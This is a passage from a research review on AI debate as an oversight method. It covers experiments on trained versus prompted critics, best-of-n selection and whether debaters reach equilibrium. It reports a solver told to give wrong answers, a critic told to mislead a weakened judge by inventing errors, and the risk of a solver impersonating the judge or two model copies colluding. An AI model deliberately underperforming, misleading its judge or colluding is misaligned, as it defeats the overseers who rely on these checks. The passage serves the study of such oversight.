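The evidence conflicts on whether an ordinary prompted critic is enough. If it were, developers could avoid much of the difficulty of training two opponents together. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn during training was no better than no critic.

The research group Arcadia Alignment found in 2026 that training the critic made little difference, but the group used a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each of 28 questions, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged them. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted whichever of several solutions would do best with the judge, and the critic submitted the most damaging of several critiques.

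On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy because the judge scored some wrong solutions above correct ones. Adding a critic corrected this, but letting the critic choose its most damaging critiques brought no significant further gain. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal mathematical proofs.

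These findings may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment's method selects from answers the model already produces, one question at a time. Long training, by contrast, can teach a solver a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, which a fixed critic may be unable to counter. The sample was also too small to detect modest benefits from a better critic.

### What training has shown about motives and equilibrium

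Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers to see whether training could override a debater's other aims. The solver did so at first, and once wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training then overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy peaked at about its usual level. In one experiment, they also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic invented errors throughout training, but the solver still learned to answer correctly.

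Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal that a model has acquired in earlier training. The experiment therefore does not show whether two copies of a model with a shared aim would collude.

There is even less evidence on the newer protocols, which have stronger theoretical guarantees. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models for prover-estimator debate, but the models barely learned. In the economists' cheap-talk experiments, people also often fell short of the full revelation that theory allowed.

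Kenton and colleagues checked whether play between their solver and critic had settled by testing versions of the solver against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. A steady win rate would not have been enough evidence, because both sides might have been improving at the same pace. Later solvers did better against the same critic for about the first 40% of training, and later critics did better against the same solver for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear sign of the two cycling through the same strategies.

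This is the most direct evidence so far on whether trained debaters approach an equilibrium. It is limited because all the opponents came from the same training run, and each faced only versions from nearby points in that run. Training a new critic against the frozen solver would be a stronger test.
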